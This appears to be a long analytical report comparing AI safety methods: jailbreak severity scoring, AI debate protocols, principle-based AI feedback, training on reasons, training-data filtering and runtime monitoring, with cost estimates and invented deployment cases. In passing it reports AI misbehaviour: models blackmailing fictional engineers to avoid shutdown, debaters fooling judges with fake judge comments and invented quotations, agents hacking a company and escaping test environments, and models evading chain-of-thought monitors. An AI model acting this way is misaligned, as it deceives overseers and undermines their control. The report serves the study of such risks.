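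Software security shows the risk of relying on a severity score alone. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that companies that used CVSS severity to choose which flaws to fix did no better than chance. The score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a method that considers such factors. Scoring jailbreaks by severity alone has the same problem, because the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

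Who rates the severity also matters, because much of the scoring depends on judgement. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers before release. His *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes developers who listen to his findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would give both sides the same terms for arguing about severity, but the developer's view would still prevail by default.

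Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent organization maintain the scale, and suggests OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project and admits bias. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies plan a standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Such a body could make ratings more consistent, but it would have trouble persuading a government that had just overruled one of its founders.

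The choice of baseline can change a rating too. When *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compared four models in July, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. If the baseline of existing tools includes jailbroken rivals, the least protected powerful model lowers the capability gain attributed to jailbreaks of all the others. That may accurately measure the added danger, but it would also let every developer call its own jailbreaks minor because its competitors had been careless.

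Even an undisputed severity rating would not be enough for a government to decide when to withdraw a model. Anthropic's draft doesn't link any level to withdrawal, and the right threshold depends on things the axes don't measure, such as how many people rely on the model and how long a fix will take. Officials might reasonably restrict a model over a medium-severity jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix, but leave it online if the jailbreak is high-severity and the developer can block it within an hour. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. A severity rating could be one of those facts, though lawmakers would still have to choose the threshold.

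The rating also doesn't account for the drawbacks of the fix. If the Amazon bypass gave attackers nothing new, as Anthropic maintains, the new classifier added little protection and caused more false alarms for programmers. Anthropic may still have been right to accept those false alarms to get Fable 5 back online, but the reason was as much political as technical.

The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it can't rate a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon. The classifiers it accompanies also exclude fraud without malware, theft from cryptocurrency wallets and several other activities that overlap with hacking. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of these activities and that others are not harmful. A jailbreak for writing convincing scams could hurt many people and still not be rated on the scale.

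No outside organisation appears to have published a rating on either Anthropic's scale or the Forum's. FAR.AI ranks models by what it costs to break them. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems, has its own CVSS-like score and uses it to sort hundreds of submissions a month, according to its *JEF Framework Expansion*. Scoring jailbreaks at scale is therefore practical, at least for an organisation applying its own rules. It would be easy to test whether rival organisations reach the same scores. Amazon, Anthropic and the Commerce Department's testers could each rate the same 50 jailbreaks independently, then measure their agreement using kappa.

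## What debate between AI systems costs and asks of its judges

In the Fable 5 dispute, an expert could at least form an opinion of the model's output by reading it. Debate is meant for answers that nobody can check that way.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

Suppose a publisher wants to know how often the word "silver" appears in its 400-page novel, but the judge only has time to read one page. Two models, Alice and Bob, debate the answer. Alice says 212, and Bob gives a different number. Alice must then give a count for each half of the book, say 100 and 112. Since these add up to 212, at least one must be wrong if the total is wrong. Bob picks a half to dispute, Alice splits it again, and after nine splits they are arguing about a single page. The judge counts the word there. Bob wins if Alice's count for that page is wrong, but if she has been honest throughout, her count will be right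 for any page he could pick.

Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers. Working alone, a judge with limited time can confirm an answer only if it comes with a short proof. They show that with two perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time.

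"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. Without that commitment, accuracy was 74.4%, which is why debaters have to state their answers at the start.

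The theory assumes that the debaters are about equally able, that lies are harder to tell than to refute, and that training gets close to the best possible play. The judge also has to follow the argument and set aside earlier opinions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on equal ability or on one debater being truthful. They show that a single model can sometimes prove its work correct to a judge who only spot-checks it. One such case is when the result would still hold if a small share ε of the human judgements were wrong, and the number of checks then grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. However, no single-model method can do this efficiently for every problem, so in theory debate still works for a wider range of problems.

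### What each debate costs

If each debater makes one statement in each of n rounds,

Cost of one debate = 2n × cost of a statement + cost of a verdict

Suppose a debate between two AI systems has three rounds, each statement costs one cent, and a judge paid $20 an hour takes six minutes to decide. The six statements cost 6 cents and the verdict costs $2. If training takes 100,000 debates, the bill is $206,000, nearly all of it for the judges' time. If a model trained to predict human verdicts judged 99 of every 100 debates at a cent each, the bill would fall to about $9,000.

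Human judging can be too expensive even for a small study. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports on 60 debates between different models and describes getting several human verdicts on each as impractical. The study tried a panel of AI judges instead, but its main findings don't rely on the panel's verdicts because there were no human verdicts to check them against.

### Saving the debaters' and the judge's time

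Irving and colleagues' theory lets the debaters compute for as long as they like, which real models can't do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a version that reduces the work for both the honest debater and the judge. One debater writes out every step of an argument, the other points to one step that looks wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more computing than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument gets.

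The judge also has very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that for a calculation with s elementary steps, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. If the calculation has a billion steps, Alice still has to write them all down, but the judge needs at most about 33 bits to find the step Bob disputes and check it.

This kind of debate can also work when judges disagree, because a debater only has to predict how they will split. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because its method looks flawed. Alice must state how likely a person is to agree about the flaw, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the method is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

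Measuring a split precisely takes many raters. The number depends on K, which measures how much the final answer can shift when individual human judgements shift. If K is 1, the published protocol requires Alice's estimate to be accurate to within about 0.17 percentage points and calls for roughly 20 million human answers to one disputed question. So even a fixed number of human judgements can be far more than anyone could pay for. Researchers rarely try to keep such numbers small in proofs like this. About 300 answers would measure the split to within five percentage points, though the proof wouldn't cover that version.

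### Flaws that are too costly to find

Having Alice write out the whole argument is safe but takes a lot of work. Expanding only the parts that Bob disputes, as in the word count, would take less work, but Bob would have to know which part to dispute.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test tells Bob that the number isn't prime, so at least one range must contain a factor. But no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find that factor quickly, which is why the encryption system RSA relies on such numbers. Bob has to guess a range, probably guesses wrong, and loses the debate despite being right. In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but a long legal or scientific argument may have no such test.

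Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has come up in experiments as well as in theory. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) identify it as the main way their case for debate could fail, and they hope a method called prover-estimator debate will address it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice breaks a claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one part, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that part down further. This continues until they reach a question that a person can answer. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate is. If one of ten parts is false and neither debater can tell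 which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. The part that Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If Alice hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, Bob is off by about 0.01, so she gains very little by hiding flaws.

The disadvantage is that an honest Alice can lose with a correct but delicate argument, because Bob can give low probabilities to many of its parts. The guarantee for an honest Alice covers only "stable" arguments, where small changes in those probabilities can't change the conclusion much. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it is fairly stable, since many of them would have to be wrong to overturn it. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold is much less stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that people should be suspicious of an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements.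 A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the paper's original definition of stability.

The judge has only one question to answer at the end, but Bob may need a lot of computing. The proof's limit on Bob's computing grows with q × 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts an argument is split into at each level. That factor is 128 for two parts and over 10 billion for ten. Bob might need much less in practice, but the limit is far lower when arguments are split into very few parts at a time.

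### Early experiments with hidden texts

Early experiments let the debaters read a passage that the judge couldn't see, to imitate an expert who knows more than the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Judges were right 84% of the time with two human debaters and 74% with a human adviser. Debate didn't help when AI models did the arguing. Judges were then right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser.

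In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find gains with AI debaters, again using passages hidden from the judges. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 12 found debates easier to judge than a single adviser, and 13 said they relied mostly on quotations from the passage. Debate may therefore have helped mainly by getting both sides to quote the relevant evidence.

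A 2024 Google DeepMind study led by Zachary Kenton tested this by adding tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate works if nothing is hidden from the judge. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. One debater proposed an answer, the other agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was right. They scored the judges with equal weight on recognising right and wrong answers. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with a single adviser in three of the five pairs, and made no difference in the other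 two.

Debate helped when Bob, the critic, was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked Bob's objections rather than repeating them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed for one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could easily test both conditions before paying for debates.

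Elasky and colleagues also tested whether the gain came simply from running a second model. They tried two separate advisers, much as Arnesen, Rein and Michael had done in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) to measure the value of rebuttal. On the programming problems, two advisers still helped less than debate. But a single critique from Bob helped as much as a full debate, so a developer who only needs a verdict can skip the later rounds.

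### Training with debate

Debate may be more useful for training a model than for checking one answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve mathematics problems as Alice and to criticise the solutions as Bob, with a weaker model as judge. When they trained Alice without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge itself, and accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

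The stability matters more than the two extra points. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy stays at its peak is valuable.

Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early runs Bob won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for honest explanations. They think current models will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way like this. With a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations, and letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable. Rebuttals may therefore be worth including in training, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

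Debate also took more training steps. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. The judge gave eight verdicts on every exchange, which is practical only when the judge is a model.

### Human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on debates about ten scientific and technological developments. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The judges chose between a true statement and a false one before the debate and again after it.

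| Judge (Carro and colleagues) | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People started with a low score partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. A single adviser didn't help them, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, but perhaps not very far. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, so the 57.6% score with debate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 68%. That range includes 50%, the score expected from guessing between two statements.

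The AI results are a reason to be cautious about replacing human judges to save money, since debate helped neither Gemma nor Claude Sonnet 4. Supporters of debate can reasonably reply that nobody would choose a model as small as Gemma to supervise a powerful one. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use the previous generation of models as judges, which would be much closer in ability to the debaters. That objection is weaker for Claude Sonnet 4, which was a capable model.

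### Judges who disagree about facts

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whichever debater agreed with them. They suggested using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or training people to judge.

There is some evidence that debate reduces this problem. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. When a single adviser argued against a judge's initial belief, judges' accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% overall, and from 65.5% to 52.6% among those with mainstream views. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, especially those with mainstream views.

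Using several judges also seems to help when they vote independently. In Carro and colleagues' study, the accuracy of majority votes by people rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Among AI judges, requiring a panel of three copies of the same model to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, including when they were right. Developers who want reliable verdicts should therefore be wary of requiring consensus.

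### Judges who disagree about values

Voting can't settle differences in aims among judges, just as it can't among raters. Suppose the publisher asks Alice and Bob whether "keep an eye on the butler" is an acceptable reply to the sleepless reader. They could narrow the dispute to whether the reader's peace of mind matters more than the author's surprise ending. Judges could disagree about that without any of them being wrong, and training on their verdicts would teach the debaters only what those judges prefer.

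*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) similarly contrasts solving equations, where the most convincing answer is also the most accurate, with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions and found that models tended to choose positions that matched the judge's views. The second speaker also had an advantage when the debaters took turns. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from mathematics, and that a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a flattering one when there is no objective answer.

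Debate can still help with the factual parts of a value question. Alice and Bob could establish whether the hint gives the murderer away, or whether the publisher's specification forbids hints. They could also predict what share of readers would object, using the method from the caffeine example, but the publisher would have to decide how many objections were too many.

Irving and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest testing whether longer debates reduce bias on moral questions where people's first answers tend to be biased. They also want judges to reward a debater who argues successfully that a question has no confident answer. In their holiday example, Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would have to find an advantage of one that settles the matter. This would let a debate end honestly when the judges' values conflict. But Irving and colleagues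 point out that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know.

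## How cost and disagreement affect the choice of method

Developers can also shape a model's behaviour without adversarial methods. They can have another AI model correct its answers against written principles, train it on the reasons for behaving well, filter dangerous material out of its training data, or monitor it in use. These methods differ from adversarial training, and from each other, in their one-off cost, their cost per use, how much agreement they need about what they should achieve, and the evidence they produce.

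### AI feedback guided by written principles

In a common way of training a chatbot, people rank several answers to the same prompt. A second model learns to predict the rankings and supplies the rewards for training. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, note that developers often replace the people with a language model because it is cheaper. The language model can rank answers against a list of principles, or rewrite an answer to comply with them. If the publisher's chatbot drafts "keep an eye on the butler", the language model can compare the draft with the rule against revealing the murderer and replace it with a remark about how well the author hides her clues. The chatbot then trains on the new version.

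In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had a model check each answer in a training set against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrite it. After training on the set, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios, compared with 19% without the rewriting step.

The developer pays for this training once, and the finished model costs no more to run. People also have less to agree on, because they can debate the principles instead of thousands of separate answers. But if a principle is vague, the AI applies its own interpretation. Replacing human raters with a model also doesn't add the views of people the raters didn't represent. Spelda and Stritecky cite evidence that the preferences used in training represent only some social groups.

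### Training on reasons and ethical advice

*Teaching Claude Why* also examined which kinds of training carry over to new situations. In earlier tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on scenarios much like the tests. About 10,000 examples of good behaviour, or 30 million tokens, reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included Claude's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens it fell to about 1%.

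Researchers then trained a model on conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the tests as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. It also improved the model's results on a broader automated audit, which training on the test-like scenarios had not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than its successor Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

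The publisher could try something similar by training its chatbot on a conversation with a reader who wants to tell a friend the ending before the friend has finished the book. The chatbot would explain why the friend might mind. If the lesson carries over, the chatbot should also get better at keeping the ending secret itself.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were written to be about blackmail.

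These are strong results, but they come from one company's older models and a limited set of tests. The researchers don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and they still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak.

Training on reasons probably needs more agreement than any of the other methods. People can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help make nerve gas even if they disagree about why. But a developer that teaches a model to advise people on dilemmas has to take a position on many ethical questions, including some that divide its customers.

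### Filtering the training data

A model is less able to explain something it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A keyword list let more than 90% of the documents through without further checks. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small classifier determined which of the rest to remove.

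The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning (further training intended to restore the missing knowledge), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

The classifier used 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training did, but its share of processor time was probably larger. The whole filtering run used 80 H100 GPUs for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Training one such model would take about 16,000 GPU-hours if the processors ran at 40% of their top speed, so filtering would use almost a fifth as much GPU time as training. A developer can reuse the filtered text for later models, so the processor time is still modest, but "under 1%" understates it.

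O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack used 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the text the model had trained on. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good material than paying for computing. The documents they used for the attack and the accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that the model can still use dangerous information when somebody supplies it. A chatbot trained without a mystery novel's last chapter can't name the murderer from memory, but it could if it used a search tool to find a review that reveals the ending. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

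Filtering training data also seems to work only for removing knowledge, not general tendencies. In earlier studies, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be insulting.

The people who choose what to filter have to agree on which knowledge to withhold, and a model's users can't easily reverse the decision. *Deep Ignorance* avoided this question by using an existing test to define dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested filtering on medical knowledge, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. This made learning medicine about 7,000 times less efficient for a model with 1.8 billion parameters. A filter that strong would be very useful against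 weapons research, but disastrous if it removed the wrong knowledge.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a possible compromise from researchers at Anthropic, in which a developer stores dangerous knowledge in separate parts of the model and can switch those parts on for trusted users. The method worked in models with up to 5 billion parameters, but Anthropic had not applied it to its products.

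### Monitoring models in use

Monitoring looks for bad behaviour as it happens, without changing the model. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which search the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

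OpenAI estimated in August that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing for the work it covers, not to the company's total computing, though the percentage varied a lot between kinds of work. The system covered reinforcement learning and tests in which OpenAI's stronger models used tools, plus all tool use by Astra, a model that the company thought might be dangerously good at hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

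Whether adding 20% to computing costs for monitoring is expensive depends on what the monitoring prevents. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the hack (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Avoiding one such investigation a year would pay for monitoring $20 million to $75 million worth of computing. This comparison excludes the harm to the hacked company.

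Monitoring produces evidence about real behaviour, which a test can only imitate. In September, OpenAI's monitors caught a research model exploiting a setup mistake to get some internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. But a monitor leaves no record of the behaviour it misses, so a month without alerts could mean that the model behaved well or that the monitor works poorly. Staff also have to agree in advance on what justifies stopping work, because they may have only 30 minutes to decide.

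### The methods compared

| Method | One-off cost | Cost per use | What people must agree on | Evidence produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming and adversarial training | Testers, judges and repeated training | None | Which answers count as failures | Successful attacks and the effort they took |
| AI feedback | A model checks each training answer | None | The wording of the principles | Compliance as judged by a model |
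| Training on reasons | Small in tests (3 million tokens) | None | Which ethical reasons to teach | Behaviour in situations unlike the training |
| Data filtering | Under 1% of training operations, but requires training from scratch | None | Which knowledge to withhold | The effort needed to restore the knowledge |
| Monitoring | Building the system | About 20% of the computing it covers, plus staff | What triggers an alert or a pause | A record of real behaviour |

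Costs vary widely between versions of these methods. Anthropic's newer safeguard classifiers add only about 1% to running costs, but they screen conversations for a few dangerous subjects, while OpenAI's system investigates long sequences of actions. Debate would add the cost of a judge's time to each question or training example.

### Whether the alternatives only move the cost

A supporter of adversarial methods could reply that the alternatives don't avoid the expense of attacks, because somebody has to attack them too. The developers of the alternatives largely agree. Kutasov and colleagues call for adversarial testing of models trained with their methods. The main evidence for data filtering comes from attacks on the filtered models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks and red teaming among the ways the company checks its monitors.

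Spelda and Stritecky go further and argue that no amount of training and red teaming can guarantee safety. They compare a language model with ordinary software, where even a simple program can have too many paths for anyone to test them all. A tester has to infer from a sample how the program will behave on the untested paths, and nobody knows how the errors are distributed. The same problem applies to the alternatives, since developers also judge those by a sample of tests.

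Testing by attack is unavoidable, but the total work can still differ depending on how a developer uses the attacks. A developer who uses them only for testing can run them on a finished model, while one who also uses them for training has to search for new attacks each time the model changes.

Keeping attacks out of the training data also keeps them useful as tests. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios that resembled the test, its score improved more than its general behaviour did. They considered this risky because it made remaining problems harder to detect. If the publisher trains its chatbot on every attack that its red team finds, it can no longer learn much from those attacks about how the chatbot handles new ones. The attacks remain a fair test if the publisher trains the chatbot on advice about spoilers instead.

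### Whether adversarial work favours narrow harms

Cost and disagreement could also affect which harms developers look for. An adversarial method needs a verdict on each attempt, which is easier to get for nerve agents than for bias, where even well-chosen raters may disagree. Long-term effects are harder still, because no judge can tell from one transcript whether a year of nightly conversations with a chatbot will make somebody lonelier. A study that followed 500 people for a year at $100 each would cost $50,000 and produce one result, long after the developer had replaced the model.

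As one would therefore expect, some adversarial work has moved towards weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to block help with weapons, and its severity scale for jailbreaks covers only cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis left bias and manipulation out of its Safety Index. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of new research, compares two companies' detectors for inspecting their models' internal activity. Anthropic's look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's look for help with cyberattacks.

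OpenAI's policies seem to have drifted similarly. In 2023, OpenAI told the UK AI Safety Summit that it would track persuasion as a frontier risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and AI systems that copy themselves. In November 2026, EconoTimes listed the company's risk ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, but none for persuasion.

There is also good evidence that developers test for more than weapons risks. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) describes a network of outside red teamers who look for societal harms as well as weapons and cyber risks. Before releasing GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. That range of languages suggests that the testing was not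 limited to weapons. Google DeepMind's *STAR* study covered hate speech and stereotypes, among other things, and Anthropic's blackmail tests have nothing to do with weapons.

Severity could also explain the focus on weapons. A successful attack with a biological weapon could kill many people, so a developer might start there even if bias were just as easy to judge. Developers also spend heavily on cybersecurity, although its harms are hard to define, as the false alarms from Claude Fable 5's safeguards showed. This suggests that severity matters more than ease of definition. The treatment of persuasion suggests the opposite, since large-scale manipulation could be very harmful but is hard to measure, and OpenAI seems to have given it less prominence.

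The claim probably holds for the most expensive defences but not for red teaming in general. Developers do use red teaming to look for bias and other social harms. They are much less likely to build a classifier, offer a bounty or design a severity scale for these harms, because each of those requires a firm rule about what counts as harmful.

### When the law removes the choice

Some developers cannot legally skip adversarial testing. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document it. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

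The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act also apply to developers who don't sign. The code lists red teaming as an evaluation method and calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. A developer can still choose filtering or monitoring as its main defence, but it has to show that the defence withstands attack.

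The code also settles part of the disagreement over what to test for by naming four risks that signatories must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Cost and disagreement would tend to make developers neglect harms such as manipulation, so the law can widen adversarial work as well as require it. But the code doesn't make manipulation easier to judge, and developers will still have to decide how to distinguish it from persuasion.

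Companies may keep separate legal and internal standards. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the EU's code and a Californian law on frontier AI. That framework depends on legal thresholds for computing, while the company's Preparedness Framework does not and may define catastrophic risk differently. Courts could also impose duties. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped from testing environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards.

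### Analysis: three choices

The three cases below are invented, and the recommendations are inferences from the costs and results above, not published findings.

#### A small team releasing an open-weight model

Suppose five people are training a 7-billion-parameter model to help biology students, and they plan to publish its weights so that anyone can download and change it. They won't be able to monitor how people use their copies, and users can run the model without any safeguard classifier. The team could teach the model to refuse dangerous requests with a form of adversarial training that may cost as little as $11. But Spelda and Stritecky cite research showing that fewer than 100 training examples can undo a model's safety training.

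The costs favour data filtering. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, the 2,880 GPU-hours in *Deep Ignorance* come to about $8,600, and a team that filters its data pays nothing after release. The team should also try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such attacks as necessary for judging the worst an open model could do.

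Before training starts, the team has to agree on which biology to remove. This is difficult when the model is meant for biology students, who need to know how viruses spread. The team can't correct a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded, so it should ask both teachers and biosecurity experts what to remove.

Filtering would be a poor choice if the team mainly feared abusive language, because it works badly for general tendencies. It would also come too late if the team were adapting somebody else's finished model, in which case the best option would be to start from a model whose developer had already applied filtering. Better ways of making safeguards resist fine-tuning could also change the decision, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that such resistance has so far been hard to achieve robustly. If the model proved dangerous whenever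 it had a search tool, the team might have to keep the weights private.

EU law probably wouldn't require the team to run adversarial tests. A model like the one in *Deep Ignorance* takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, which is less than 1/400 of the legal threshold.

#### A large laboratory serving a model online

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year running a model that people use through its website. It can spread a one-off cost over billions of requests, but each 1% added to its running costs is another $10 million a year. Monitoring all traffic at a 20% overhead would cost $200 million a year. Monitoring only the riskiest tenth would cost $20 million, and a light classifier on all traffic would add about $10 million.

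Given these costs, the laboratory would do best to combine several methods. It would train the model on reasons, screen all traffic with a light classifier and save full monitoring for work where the model can do the most damage, such as running code with internet access. It would still pay for strong attackers, mainly to test these defences. It shouldn't rely on monitoring alone for the public version. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's view that the model's underlying alignment is the main protection in large public deployments, and that "There is no substitute for this."

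The laboratory has to agree on a specification, because training a model on reasons requires deciding which reasons to teach. It also has to decide who can pause a training run and on what evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would at least make them have some of the argument before a warning sign appears.

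The balance would shift if monitoring became less reliable. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) indicates that models will become harder to monitor this way, because they are getting better at reasoning without writing it down and at controlling what they write. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that a developer could sometimes get similar ability from a smaller model that reasons for longer, which is easier to monitor but takes more computing overall. If that became the only way to keep monitoring useful, the real overhead could be well above 20%, and the laboratory would have more reason to spend on training or filtering.

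#### A public body buying a model

A city housing office wants a chatbot to explain who qualifies for help with rent. The office can't filter the training data or teach the model ethics, because the supplier has already made those decisions. It can choose between suppliers, test their products and set conditions in the contract.

The costs favour a small red team aimed at the office's own work. The office has no reason to repeat the supplier's tests for weapons and cyberattacks, which may have cost millions, but those tests don't show whether the chatbot will discourage a tenant with poor English from applying for money she is entitled to. At the $3 the publisher paid for each attack and verdict, 1,000 attempts would cost $3,000. Even if none succeeded, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 150 bad answers a year if tenants asked 50,000 similar questions. So the office would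 also need to have people check a sample of real conversations and to give tenants an easy way to reach a human.

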